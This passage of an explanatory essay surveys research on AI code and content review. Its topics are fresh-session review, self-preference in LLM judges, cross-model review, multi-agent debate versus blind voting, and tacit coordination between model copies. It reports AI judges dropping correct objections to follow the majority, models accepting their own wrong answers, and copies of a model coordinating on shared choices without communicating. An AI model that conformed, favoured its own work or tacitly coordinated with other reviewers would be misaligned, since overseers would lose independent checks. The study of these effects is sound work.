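Song counted the errors that reviewers found. He had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and planted five errors in each. For example, one function for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day. The same model reviewed each of the 30 items three times under each of four conditions, for 360 reviews.

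A program compared each review with the list of planted errors. *Precision* is the share of a review's findings that match a planted error, and *recall* is the share of planted errors that the review found. *F1* combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a piece contains five planted errors, and a review reports four problems, two of which match planted errors. The review has a precision of 50%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 44%. A reviewer can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or by reporting only one obvious fault.

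| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

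(Song calculated each score per review and then averaged, so the F1 column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.)

The fresh session found a slightly smaller share of the errors (recall) than a single review in the old session, but its F1 score was higher because fewer of its findings were false alarms.

The first version of the paper made the stronger claim that a fresh session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking was the same in every run. Song withdrew this after checking his records. He had tested only the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2%. It scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two, and ranked first in neither. He also found that 92% of the findings in one run of the single same-session review appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. He could not confirm that they were real model output, so he excluded the run. Its score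 of 19.4%, well below the other two runs of that condition, had made the fresh session look better.

Song then averaged the remaining runs and retested the gaps. The p-values (the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference) were 0.004 for the second same-session review, 0.057 for the fresh session with the request, and 0.26 for the single same-session review. Only the first is below the usual 0.05 threshold. With the doubtful run included, all three would have been below it.

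Song concludes that anyone who wants a second review should do it in a fresh session. This seems a little too strong, because the prompts he later published show that in the second same-session review he asked the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. A model that followed this instruction may have left out errors it had already reported, which would lower its score.

A fairer comparison uses the combined findings of two reviews. In Song's follow-up study from October 2026, two fresh sessions together matched 30.0% to 42.7% of the planted errors, depending on which runs he paired. A first and second review in the same session matched 53 of 150 (35.3%) in the first run, which is within that range.

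The measurements are also rough. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones mostly in English, but the matching program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed correct findings in English. It could also credit a finding for pointing to the right line without identifying the fault, and it counted genuine faults as false alarms if Song had not planted them. He regards the remaining records for Claude's reviews as unverified. The results also come from one author, one writing model and 30 pieces of work, so a gap of one or two points is weak evidence.

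### Reviewers that favour their own work

A fresh session hides the conversation, but the model may still recognise its own style or find its own reasoning convincing. Researchers call a model's tendency to favour its own output *self-preference*. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models preferred their own news summaries to those of other models, and that models better at recognising their own text had a stronger preference.

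Later work has found other explanations for much of this effect. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, or it may vote for its own wrong answer to a hard question because it can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by looking at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two. They replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge voted for the substitute as often as it had for its own answer, its vote had nothing to do with authorship. They repeated four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries, and found that such uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

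Some bias remained, and in one model family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it was larger in the bigger models. On a test of general helpfulness, models with up to 3 billion weights showed no excess preference for their own poor answers. The excess was 4.9 percentage points at 7 billion weights, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. These are old models, so it is hard to say whether the trend continues.

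*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then graded one another's selections. The models wrote no text, so judges could not identify them by style. When judges were not told which model had made each selection, self-preference disappeared after the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges. Those two barely distinguished between selections, with at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

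Labels did change the scores. A selection labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 out of 7, and one labelled as another model's about 4.5, whether or not the label was true. A designer loses nothing by leaving such labels out. (Identity has a related effect when agents debate one another.)

Hiding names does not always remove a model's preference for its own answers, though. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked the same answers, even with the names hidden. Showing the names made the effect slightly smaller. This is consistent with Chae and colleagues' result if the preference comes from the wording or content of an answer, because the models in their test had only chosen from a list.

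In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models answered questions about medical images and then checked their own answers in a fresh context with the author hidden. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each model also checked wrong answers from all six. After adjusting for differences in how lenient the checkers were and how plausible the errors were, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

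When the models answered the same questions again without seeing their first answers, they repeated the error, or gave a compatible one, in 79.0% of cases. So a preference for their own work is probably not why they miss their errors. A mistake looks right to the model that made it for the same reasons that led to the mistake, and a clean context doesn't remove those reasons.

Jin and colleagues got better results by hiding more and asking a narrower question. In their method, one run of the model answers the question without seeing the proposed answer. The model then turns the difference between the two answers into a specific check, such as which lung a shadow is in. A fresh run sees only the image and the check, and records what it observes. The model then decides which answer the observation supports. With this method, the model accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often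 than with the best alternative that also worked without the proposed answer. For the refund button, the equivalent would be to ask a fresh reviewer what the code does on a second press, without saying what anyone expects.

### Bringing in a different model

The October study added reviewers from other developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. They reviewed the same 30 pieces, all written by Claude, without seeing the writer's conversation.

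One fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64, or 42.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two pairs is about 7 to 22 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. These were among the best runs, but even the weakest mixed pair found 44.7%, more than the best pair of Claude reviews.

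Most of the 14-point gain may have come from having a better reviewer, rather than from different models having different blind spots. GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude when each worked alone, so replacing a Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review would help even if their blind spots were similar. On the 29 pieces where GPT-5.4 could be used twice, its two reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. This difference of about 4 points could easily be chance.

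If the two reviewers' misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have found about 64% of the errors. Adding a third model raised the total to only 58.0%, leaving 42.0% that none of the three found. Correlated errors limit voting panels in the same way.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker reviewer from another developer, did no better than a fresh Claude session. Its F1 was 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it, against 28.6% for the Claude session. Song attributed 9.4% of the outside models' false findings to the reviewer's own training. In most of these cases, the false finding was that a real feature or tool did not exist.

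An independent experiment also suggests that model ability matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which ran in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, to draft solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each problem and draft and returned a final program, without being able to run the code. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

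| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

When GPT reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired 3 failing programs and broke 13 working ones. Claude's review greatly improved GPT's drafts, but the result was still no better than Claude's unreviewed work. GPT also gained 12.9 points from reviewing its own drafts in a fresh context, so a useful review doesn't require a second model. The experiment did not test review inside the original conversation. Its reviewers also rewrote the code, whereas reviewers in the shop would only comment on it and so couldn't break it directly.

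There is some evidence that a reviewer checks work better when it differs from the solver, apart from how able it is. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and used models to check the answers. They measured how much more often the solver's answers were right when the checker accepted them than overall. This gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the solver came from another model family. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

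The comparison between families may still partly reflect differences in the models' ability. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that checkers catch the errors of weak models more easily than those of strong ones, and a strong model checking other families will often be checking weaker models. They also found that models that are better at solving problems are generally better at checking them. A cleaner experiment would use two equally able models as both writers and reviewers, and test each reviewer with and without access to the writer's conversation.

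Song looked for the same result in another dataset, made up of published attempts by models to detect errors in 900 answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2. Adding a check by a different model caught only 0.5 percentage points more errors than two checks by the model that had written the answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He says this neither confirms nor contradicts his main result, because the tasks and models were so different.

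### Withholding the requirements

Song suspected that reviewers who see the original request would only check the work against it and overlook other faults. In the March experiment, the fresh Claude session scored 28.6% without the request and 23.8% with it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

In the October study, withholding the request raised F1 by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance, and they depend on how he treated reviews that crashed or returned unreadable output. If those count as reviews that found nothing, Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 points and GPT-5.4 also gains 0.9. This is at most slight evidence that weaker reviewers do better with less to read.

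The choice of errors may also have favoured withholding. A reader can spot a contradiction or a wrong fact without knowing what the customer asked for, but needs to see the request to notice a forgotten requirement. If the shop had asked for a confirmation email and the writer left it out, a reviewer who saw only the code could not know it was missing. If the shop gives the request to only some of its reviewers, the combiner should not treat a code-only approval as evidence that the work meets the request.

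The company GA technologies divides information among its reviewers in a similar way. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes its review system, Kleene, which starts three kinds of reviewer without the conversation history of the agent that launches them. One kind works from the source code alone, another can consult outside sources, and the third receives written review rules and opens those that seem relevant. In the shop, one such rule could be to check what happens when a customer presses a button twice.

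## Should agents see one another's answers before they decide?

A reviewer that works alone never reads another reviewer's good objection. Suppose one of the shop's three reviewers presses the refund button twice in a test and sees two refunds. If the other two approve, the combiner adds the faulty change by two votes to one. In *multi-agent debate*, agents answer, read one another's answers and revise over several rounds. The two that approved could then reject the change, but the one that found the fault could also switch to approving it.

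In the usual version, which Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, the opening round is blind, and each agent answers without seeing the others. The software then gives every agent the question, its own answer, and the answers and reasons of its colleagues, and asks it to answer again. All the agents revise at the same time, so each reads what the others wrote in the previous round. After a fixed number of rounds, the software takes a majority vote. (Researchers also use the word "debate" for a contest between two opponents before a judge, which is a different procedure.)

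A debating panel can beat a single agent even if the debate itself adds nothing, because the panel has several votes and each agent gets several attempts. To measure what debate adds, researchers have to compare it with a vote on the blind answers and with *isolated revision*, where the same agents revise for the same number of rounds but see only their own earlier work. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) reports that one exchange of feedback between two models improved on the models' solo accuracy in 19 of 21 settings, by about 7% on average, but some models gained more from reflecting alone than from debating.

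### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from the effect of debating. They gave five copies of a small model seven tests, ranging from arithmetic to medical questions, and varied which agents read one another's answers. The best form of debate beat a single agent but did worse than a blind vote, in which no agent saw another's answer. One copy of Qwen2.5 7B was right 72.1% of the time on average, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a blind vote of five copies 76.9%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. On arithmetic, Qwen's blind vote was right 99% of the time. When every agent read all the others' answers, accuracy was 76% after two rounds and 67% after three.

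Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of how agents revise their answers. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents, including itself, that gave that answer.

Suppose each of three reviewers starts with a weight of 3 on the right verdict and 2 on the wrong one, so each is right with probability 3/5, or 60%. After the blind round, each adds three to its total weight, and the split depends on how many of the three were right:

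| Right verdicts in the blind round | Probability of this result | Each reviewer's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The average of the new chances, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 60%. Some panels talk themselves into the right verdict and others out of it, and the two effects cancel. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*, which means that the expected next value always equals the present one. If p is an agent's chance of being right, the theorem can be written as

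expected p after the next round = p now,

and it holds whenever p equals the average among the agents whose answers it reads, again counting itself. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition.

The theorem is about one agent's accuracy, which can stay the same while the panel gets worse. After the exchange, all three reviewers have read the same three verdicts and shifted in the same direction, so their next verdicts are no longer independent. In the example, the majority is right 64.8% of the time in the blind round and 64.2% afterwards. The chance that all three are wrong rises from 6.4% to 7.8%, and no later round can lower it on average.

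Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of real agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. They also tried to steer the agents toward correct answers. Freezing each Qwen agent's answer once it was correct raised the panel's average accuracy to as much as 83.6%, but this requires the answer key. In a version that doesn't need the key, each agent copied the previous round's majority 30% of the time. That version reached 76.3% at best, slightly less than the blind vote.

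An obvious objection to the model is that its agents count answers without weighing the evidence behind them. A reviewer that has seen two refunds in a log has the same influence as one that glanced at the code and guessed. If agents could tell the difference, the cancellation would fail.

### A model in which one good argument wins

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, built a model in which agents can tell the difference. They assume that behind every answer is a *latent concept*, an interpretation of the task that the agent does not state. One reviewer may take the shop's task to be "cancel and refund an order" and another "cancel and refund an order safely, however often the customer presses". Each agent treats its colleagues' answers as evidence about which interpretation is correct and updates by Bayes' rule:

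new belief in a concept ∝ prior belief × P(task | concept) × P(answer 1 | concept) × P(answer 2 | concept) × ...

Some invented numbers show how a minority can win. Suppose a reviewer gives the two interpretations equal odds. Two of the answers it reads are plain approvals, which have a 40% probability under the correct interpretation and 60% under the mistaken one. The other answer describes two refunds in the log, which has a 20% probability under the correct interpretation and 1% under the mistaken one. The odds in favour of the correct interpretation are then

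(0.4 / 0.6)² × (0.20 / 0.01) ≈ 8.9 to 1,

or about 90%. A vote would have approved the change, and in Choi and colleagues' model the two approvals would have pulled everyone toward approval.

Hu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the outcome of the debate is more likely to be right than the blind majority. The result depends mainly on two of those assumptions. The first is that at least one blind answer fits the correct concept better than it fits any other, so the theorem does not apply if no reviewer thought of a second press. The second is that the agents' answers are independent of one another once the concept is fixed.

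The independence assumption is hard to maintain after the first exchange. Hu and colleagues concede that it may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases. In the example, eight plain approvals would outweigh the report of two refunds, even if seven of the approvals only repeated the eighth. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same kind of model to explain why debate tends to amplify views the agents already share. In that model, answers that agree quickly dominate the calculation.

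Hu and colleagues' experiments only partly match their theorem. They compared debate with voting in 22 combinations of model and test, using seven copies of one model each time. Debate was more accurate in 15, less accurate in six and level in one. The differences ranged from a loss of 7.8 points to a gain of 4.1, and averaged a gain of 0.3. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest of the models tested, gained on all six of its tests, by about 2 points on average. The smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, never lost accuracy by debating either, so Gemini's gains may not mean that better models make better use of arguments. The experiments didn't test agents that revised their answers without seeing the others', so some of the gains may come from having more attempts.

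The two theories are compatible. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that debate is neutral when the agents are alike and everyone reads everyone, and that it can help when one agent has found something the others lack. The theories differ on what a real model does when it reads another agent's answer, and experiments have to settle that.

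### The same agents, revising alone

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debate with isolated revision on 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety. Each panel had three copies of one small model. In the isolated condition, every agent received the same message as in the debate, but without the other agents' answers. The table shows results after three rounds, in percentage points, for questions that had a reference answer, fixed options and a readable reply from every agent.

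| | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: debate minus blind vote | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers: debate minus isolated revision | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

The gain for Llama could easily be chance. So debate raised accuracy by about one point at most, and the panels were also unanimously wrong more often. Isolated revision doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. Llama's accuracy fell when its agents revised alone, so debate clearly beat isolated revision for that model. The comparison was inconclusive for the other two.

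Batra and colleagues continued the process for twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Where the agents had first disagreed, 94% to 99% of the debating panels were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36% of the isolated ones. They calculated the effective number of votes with the same formula that Kohli applied to his nine judges. Three isolated agents were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent votes, but three debaters were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07, so an operator who receives three approvals after a long debate has roughly one independent opinion.

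When a panel split two to one and later became unanimous, it settled on the majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, so the minority sometimes won. Seeing another agent's reasoning with the final answer removed shifted Qwen's preference about twice as much as seeing the answer alone. This is evidence against the pure counting model, though *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) warns that an eloquent wrong argument can defeat sound reasoning.

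Another experiment by Batra and colleagues suggests that agents often decide before they have thought the argument through. The researchers interrupted agents that had just read other agents' messages and made them answer at once. Among agents that later changed their answer in the debate, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer when interrupted. In isolated revision, the figure was 13% to 35%. So for about half or more of the changes of mind in debate, the explanation in the transcript came after the decision, and a person who reads it to find out why a reviewer gave way may be reading a justification instead.

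Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested larger teams of ten copies of a small model over three rounds. In the debates, each agent read the responses of all nine others. In a control condition, agents read long arguments about unrelated problems instead. The table gives the share of problems each team got right.

| Test | Model | Debate | Isolated revision | Unrelated arguments |
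|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Mathematics | Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Science, logic and accounting | Qwen2.5 7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Science, logic and accounting | Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Science, logic and accounting | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

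Debate never beat isolated revision. The differences for Llama could be due to chance, and only the first row has a large sample (1,017 problems, while the others have 100 each). In that row, Qwen's agents did better after reading arguments about other problems than after reading one another's work on the problem they were solving. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the unrelated arguments may have contained useful arithmetic, but this is still a poor result for debate.

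Agents adopted the most common answer of the previous round between 26.5% and 85.5% of the time, whether or not it was right. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how often a team lost a correct answer that at least one member had given. At least one of the ten agents in Ministral's team had the right answer on 53.0% of the mathematics problems, but the team voted for it on only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. On the multiple-choice test, part of the gap is luck, because at least one of ten agents choosing among four options will often pick the right one by chance. A lucky guess is much less likely on the mathematics problems, where the answer is a large number.

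Ministral's collapse seems to have come from trouble processing a long context full of other agents' working. Its agents abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time after reading the other agents' responses, but they agreed with one another less than they did in isolated revision, so conformity doesn't explain the collapse. For Qwen and Llama, debate raised agreement well above the level of isolated revision, which does look like conformity.

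Debate also used more than twice as many tokens as isolated revision, and up to 3.4 times as many, because every agent has to read the others' reasoning in every round.

### Disagreement as a warning

Operators can use split votes to decide which answers to check. In Kohli's panel, unanimous verdicts were right much more often than split ones, so a team can send the split cases to a person or run extra tests on them. It can't do this if the agents have already persuaded one another to agree.

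Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured this loss in a setting close to the shop's. Seven judges from seven companies decided whether programs were correct, and Shu checked their verdicts by running each program's full set of tests. The judges first decided without seeing one another's answers, then debated for three rounds, in which each judge saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of reasoning from each. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, but accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

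In the blind round, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and the judges had split on 16 of them. After the last round, the majority was wrong about 22, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous. One judge had correctly found a bug but withdrew its objection, citing the vote instead of the code. It wrote, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

Shu also tried to correct the panel's decisions by replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. A single vote, however good the evidence behind it, can change the decision of seven judges only if they are split four to three. The substitution corrected the verdicts on two programs in the blind round and none after the first exchange, when too few close votes were left. Two programs are too few to show how useful the tests were.

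Most of the rise in agreement would have occurred without any contact between the judges. When Shu asked them to reconsider carefully on their own, unanimity rose 79.6% as much as it did in the debate. Showing them the real verdicts without reasons produced 91.5% of the debate's rise, and adding the reasons raised unanimity by only another 4.3 percentage points. This weakens the case for isolated revision as a way to preserve disagreement. Judges that converge alone haven't copied one another, and some may have corrected a slip, but the operator still loses disagreement as a warning sign. Batra and colleagues' isolated agents kept far more of their disagreement, perhaps because that comparison covered only questions on which they had initially disagreed.

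The colleagues' verdicts did control the direction of the changes. In the debate, 96.3% of the judges that changed their verdict moved toward the majority they had been shown. When Shu instead made up the verdicts at random and attached stock justifications, 89.5% of changes still followed the invented majority. The judges differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. On the same programs, Zhipu's GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts after reading the real ones, Claude Haiku 7.3%, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 26.1%. The order was almost the same with random verdicts, so a team could use made-up verdicts to find out which of its reviewers are most easily swayed.

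The experiment has a serious gap, because Shu dropped a program once any judge gave an answer that the software could not read, which removed 309 of the 600 programs. The dropped programs were harder, since 28.5% of them had begun with a four-to-three split, compared with 3.4% of those that remained. Most of the unreadable answers came from Doubao, and the rise in unanimity was similar without it (from 55.4% to 95.3%). But the results still mainly describe programs that the judges found easy, and debate might do more good, or more harm, on the dropped ones.

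### Hiding names and limiting who reads whom

One compromise between full contact and none is to let agents read each other's answers without learning who wrote them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested this with pairs of agents that disagreed. They measured how often an agent switched to the other's answer and how often it kept its own, first when the answers had labels showing who wrote them and then without the labels.

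The labels made agents favour the colleague's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. In the most extreme case, the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 adopted its colleague's answer to medical questions 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. Identical agents that ignore authorship would split evenly, but so would agents that choose at random. Stronger evidence comes from how often agents switched answers on the same questions. Hiding the labels cut the rate at which they gave up a right answer for a wrong one by 64.3%, but cut the rate at which they accepted a correct one by only 14.9%. Choi and colleagues cite these rates as evidence of a more trustworthy debate, but the rates alone don't show how much the final vote improves.

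Batra and colleagues found a label effect in the opposite direction. When they presented a colleague's text, unchanged, as the agent's own earlier answer, the agent's odds of preferring it rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, and the labels made it favour its colleague's answer in Choi and colleagues' study but its own in Batra and colleagues'. The prompts differed, and Batra and colleagues measured the model's preference directly after the messages, whereas Choi and colleagues waited for a full written reply. Either bias is another reason to leave the labels out.

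How an answer's author is described can also matter. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, a stated track record had more influence than a title, and all three models trusted a professor with a poor record less than a colleague with no description. If a pipeline has real accuracy figures for its reviewers, they might be worth showing. Job titles such as "senior reviewer" don't indicate accuracy when every agent is a copy of the same model.

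Agents can still count how many others gave each answer even when the answers are anonymous. The judges in Shu's study saw their colleagues' verdicts without names and in random order, and they still became almost unanimous.

Another compromise is to let each agent read only a few others' answers. This saves tokens, but most of the conformity already appears when agents read two colleagues. When Bertalanič and Fortuna varied the number for Qwen, agents that read two colleagues followed the most common answer 69.4% of the time on the mathematics problems, compared with 73.4% for agents that read nine. On the other test, the figures were 77.2% and 85.5%. However many colleagues the agents read, they were no more accurate than agents that revised in isolation. *Debate or Vote* also found that panels with fewer connections between agents scored lower on average than the blind vote.

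In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) train a small controller that compares the agents' conclusions and reasoning after each round and decides which other agents each one will read next. They report better accuracy than other debate methods and much lower token use. The controller learns from questions with known answers, since you can't tell from the similarity between two arguments whether either is right. A team without such questions would have to use a controller trained on something else, such as mathematics problems, which might not work for the team's own code.

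### When an exchange might be worth having

Most of the controlled comparisons use models with 4 to 10 billion weights, and Shu's judges were mostly their developers' cheaper models. These are far weaker than the models that now write and review code, which may be better at recognising a sound objection. The limited evidence from debates shows no clear trend with model size. Choi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 32B scored about the same on school mathematics in the best debate (94.0%) as in the blind vote (94.3%). On their measures of deference, it was no more independent overall than the 7-billion-weight version.

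Debate may help more when the agents differ. The main tests in *Debate or Vote* used identical agents, the case where the theory predicts no benefit. Choi and colleagues also tested agents with assigned roles. On medical questions, with roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer, the best debate was right 84.2% of the time and the blind vote 82.4%. On school mathematics, a team with roles such as mathematician and lawyer scored 89.0% with debate and 93.7% with a blind vote. A role written into a prompt adds no knowledge, so these are weak tests of diversity. The case for an exchange is stronger when agents hold different facts, because an agent cannot get another's facts by revising its answer alone.

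Yoa and colleagues restrict the exchange between agents to cases where it seems likely to help. A leader agent first answers alone. If the model assigned high probabilities to the words of that answer, the process stops. Otherwise, a second agent challenges the answer, the leader revises it, and a third agent may then offer support. Only the leader changes its answer, so it has no majority to conform to. Yoa and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of full multi-agent systems, using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent.

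They also prove that this improves on the leader's solo accuracy, but the proof assumes that when none of the colleagues it consults has the right answer, the leader does no worse on average than if it had kept its own answer. That assumption excludes the harm done by conformity. The method also depends on the leader being unsure when it is wrong. A reviewer that had never considered a second press would probably approve the refund button with high confidence, so it would not consult any colleagues.

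The auditor that Yang and colleagues trained is a safer way to use the agents' arguments, because no agent changes its vote and so a lone dissenter can't give in to the majority.

If the shop wants its reviewers to talk, it should at least save their blind verdicts first. If those verdicts split two to one, the shop would have a reason to test the disputed behaviour, in this case by pressing the button twice, before any reviewer reads another's opinion. The reviewers could discuss the change afterwards, which might well produce a better fix, but the combiner should still count the blind verdicts.

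## How can agents coordinate without communicating?

Suppose the shop's three reviewers share no files and give their verdicts without seeing each other's. They cannot agree on a plan, but each may still be able to predict what the others will do and act on that prediction. Economists call this tacit coordination. It differs from correlated error because each agent chooses an action in the expectation that the others will choose it too.

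### Focal points

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described games in which two people who cannot talk win a prize only if they choose the same thing. When the options are heads and tails, standard game theory gives no reason to prefer either, yet people usually win by choosing heads. Heads is a focal point, and so is the Eiffel Tower for two people trying to meet in Paris.

Suppose two copies of a model choose separately, and let pᵢ be the probability that a copy chooses option i. Both choose option i with probability pᵢ × pᵢ, so over all n options

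chance of a match = p₁² + p₂² + ... + pₙ².

Two copies of a model that choose independently among 100 equally likely options have a 1% chance of matching (100 × 0.01²). If each copy picks one option half the time and the other 99 equally often, the chance rises to about 25%, nearly all of it from both picking the popular option (0.5²). Three copies would all pick that option only 12.5% of the time, so a larger group needs a stronger focal point to match as often. For two different models, the chance of matching is the sum of pᵢ × qᵢ over all options, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two models' probabilities of choosing option i.

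An agent that has no information about its partner can guarantee a 1-in-n chance of matching by choosing uniformly at random among n options, and no strategy guarantees more. The partners can do better only if they tend to favour the same options. Two copies of a model that always give their most probable answer to the same prompt will match every time, even if neither has any indication that it is playing a game.

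Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often answers match out of habit and how often because the players are trying to match. They put 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a positive number, to 301 people in the United States and to 16 models, running each model 50 times per question. In one version, any valid answer was accepted. In a second, players won only if their answer matched an unseen partner's, and in a third, only if it differed. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

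| | Free choice | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Pairs drawn from all 16 models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Most of the copies' advantage over people comes from their default answers, which matched 58% of the time without any attempt to match. But the copies also changed their answers when they had a reason to match: the number 1 made up 5.8% of the models' free choices and 78.8% of their choices when they were trying to match. The gain from trying is probably larger than the table suggests, because only the two versions with a partner included instructions to "think thoroughly". When Ballestero and colleagues added those instructions to the free choice, copies of the 14 models still available matched 45% of the time instead of 57%.

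Results varied a lot between models. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 matched less often when they tried to (79%) than when they didn't try (89%). Copies of Gemma 3 27B matched at least 92% of the time in every version, including the one where matching lost the game.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy raised matching by only 1.7 percentage points when the aim was to match, and lowered it by 2.0 points when the aim was to differ. So hiding reviewers' identities from one another would do little to prevent this kind of coordination. Using different models would do more, although even mixed pairs matched more often than people did.

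The last column matters for a team that wants its reviewers to look in different places. If the shop tells three copies to check something the others will not, two of them may well choose the same check. Copies agreed 26% of the time when they were simply told to differ, but copies of the same models agreed only 12% of the time when they first listed up to 100 valid answers and then picked one at random. The shop could also assign the checks itself, which would be simpler still.

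Ballestero and colleagues use hiring to show how duplication can lead to worse hires. In their worked example, two firms' AI agents can judge applicants by CVs or by cover letters, which are equally informative. At each firm, 69% of hires are highly productive if both agents read the same documents, compared with 73% if one reads CVs and the other reads letters.

### Where models' focal points differ from people's

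Ballestero's players had to think of their own answers. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) instead gave more than 20 models lists of options that about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had chosen from in an earlier study. The score is the match rate multiplied by the number of options, so random choices score 1 and perfect matching on a five-option question scores 5.

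The models often matched or beat the people, but again much of their lead came from a tendency to give the same answers even when picking freely. On the Amsterdam questions, people scored 1.12 when they picked freely and 1.85 when they tried to coordinate, while Meta's Llama models scored 2.02 and 2.24. On the Nottingham questions, people clearly coordinated better than the models in the main comparison, which covered seven models from three families. Models agreed more with others from their own family. Llama models scored 2.50 on those questions and Qwen models 2.14, against 2.18 for people.

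The models failed mostly on questions with a cultural answer. When asked to coordinate on one of five times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two options. People chose Florida from a list of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, while the models tended to choose the first option. People mostly chose 2000 from the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. A person trying to predict which option isolated models would coordinate on could easily miss one like that.

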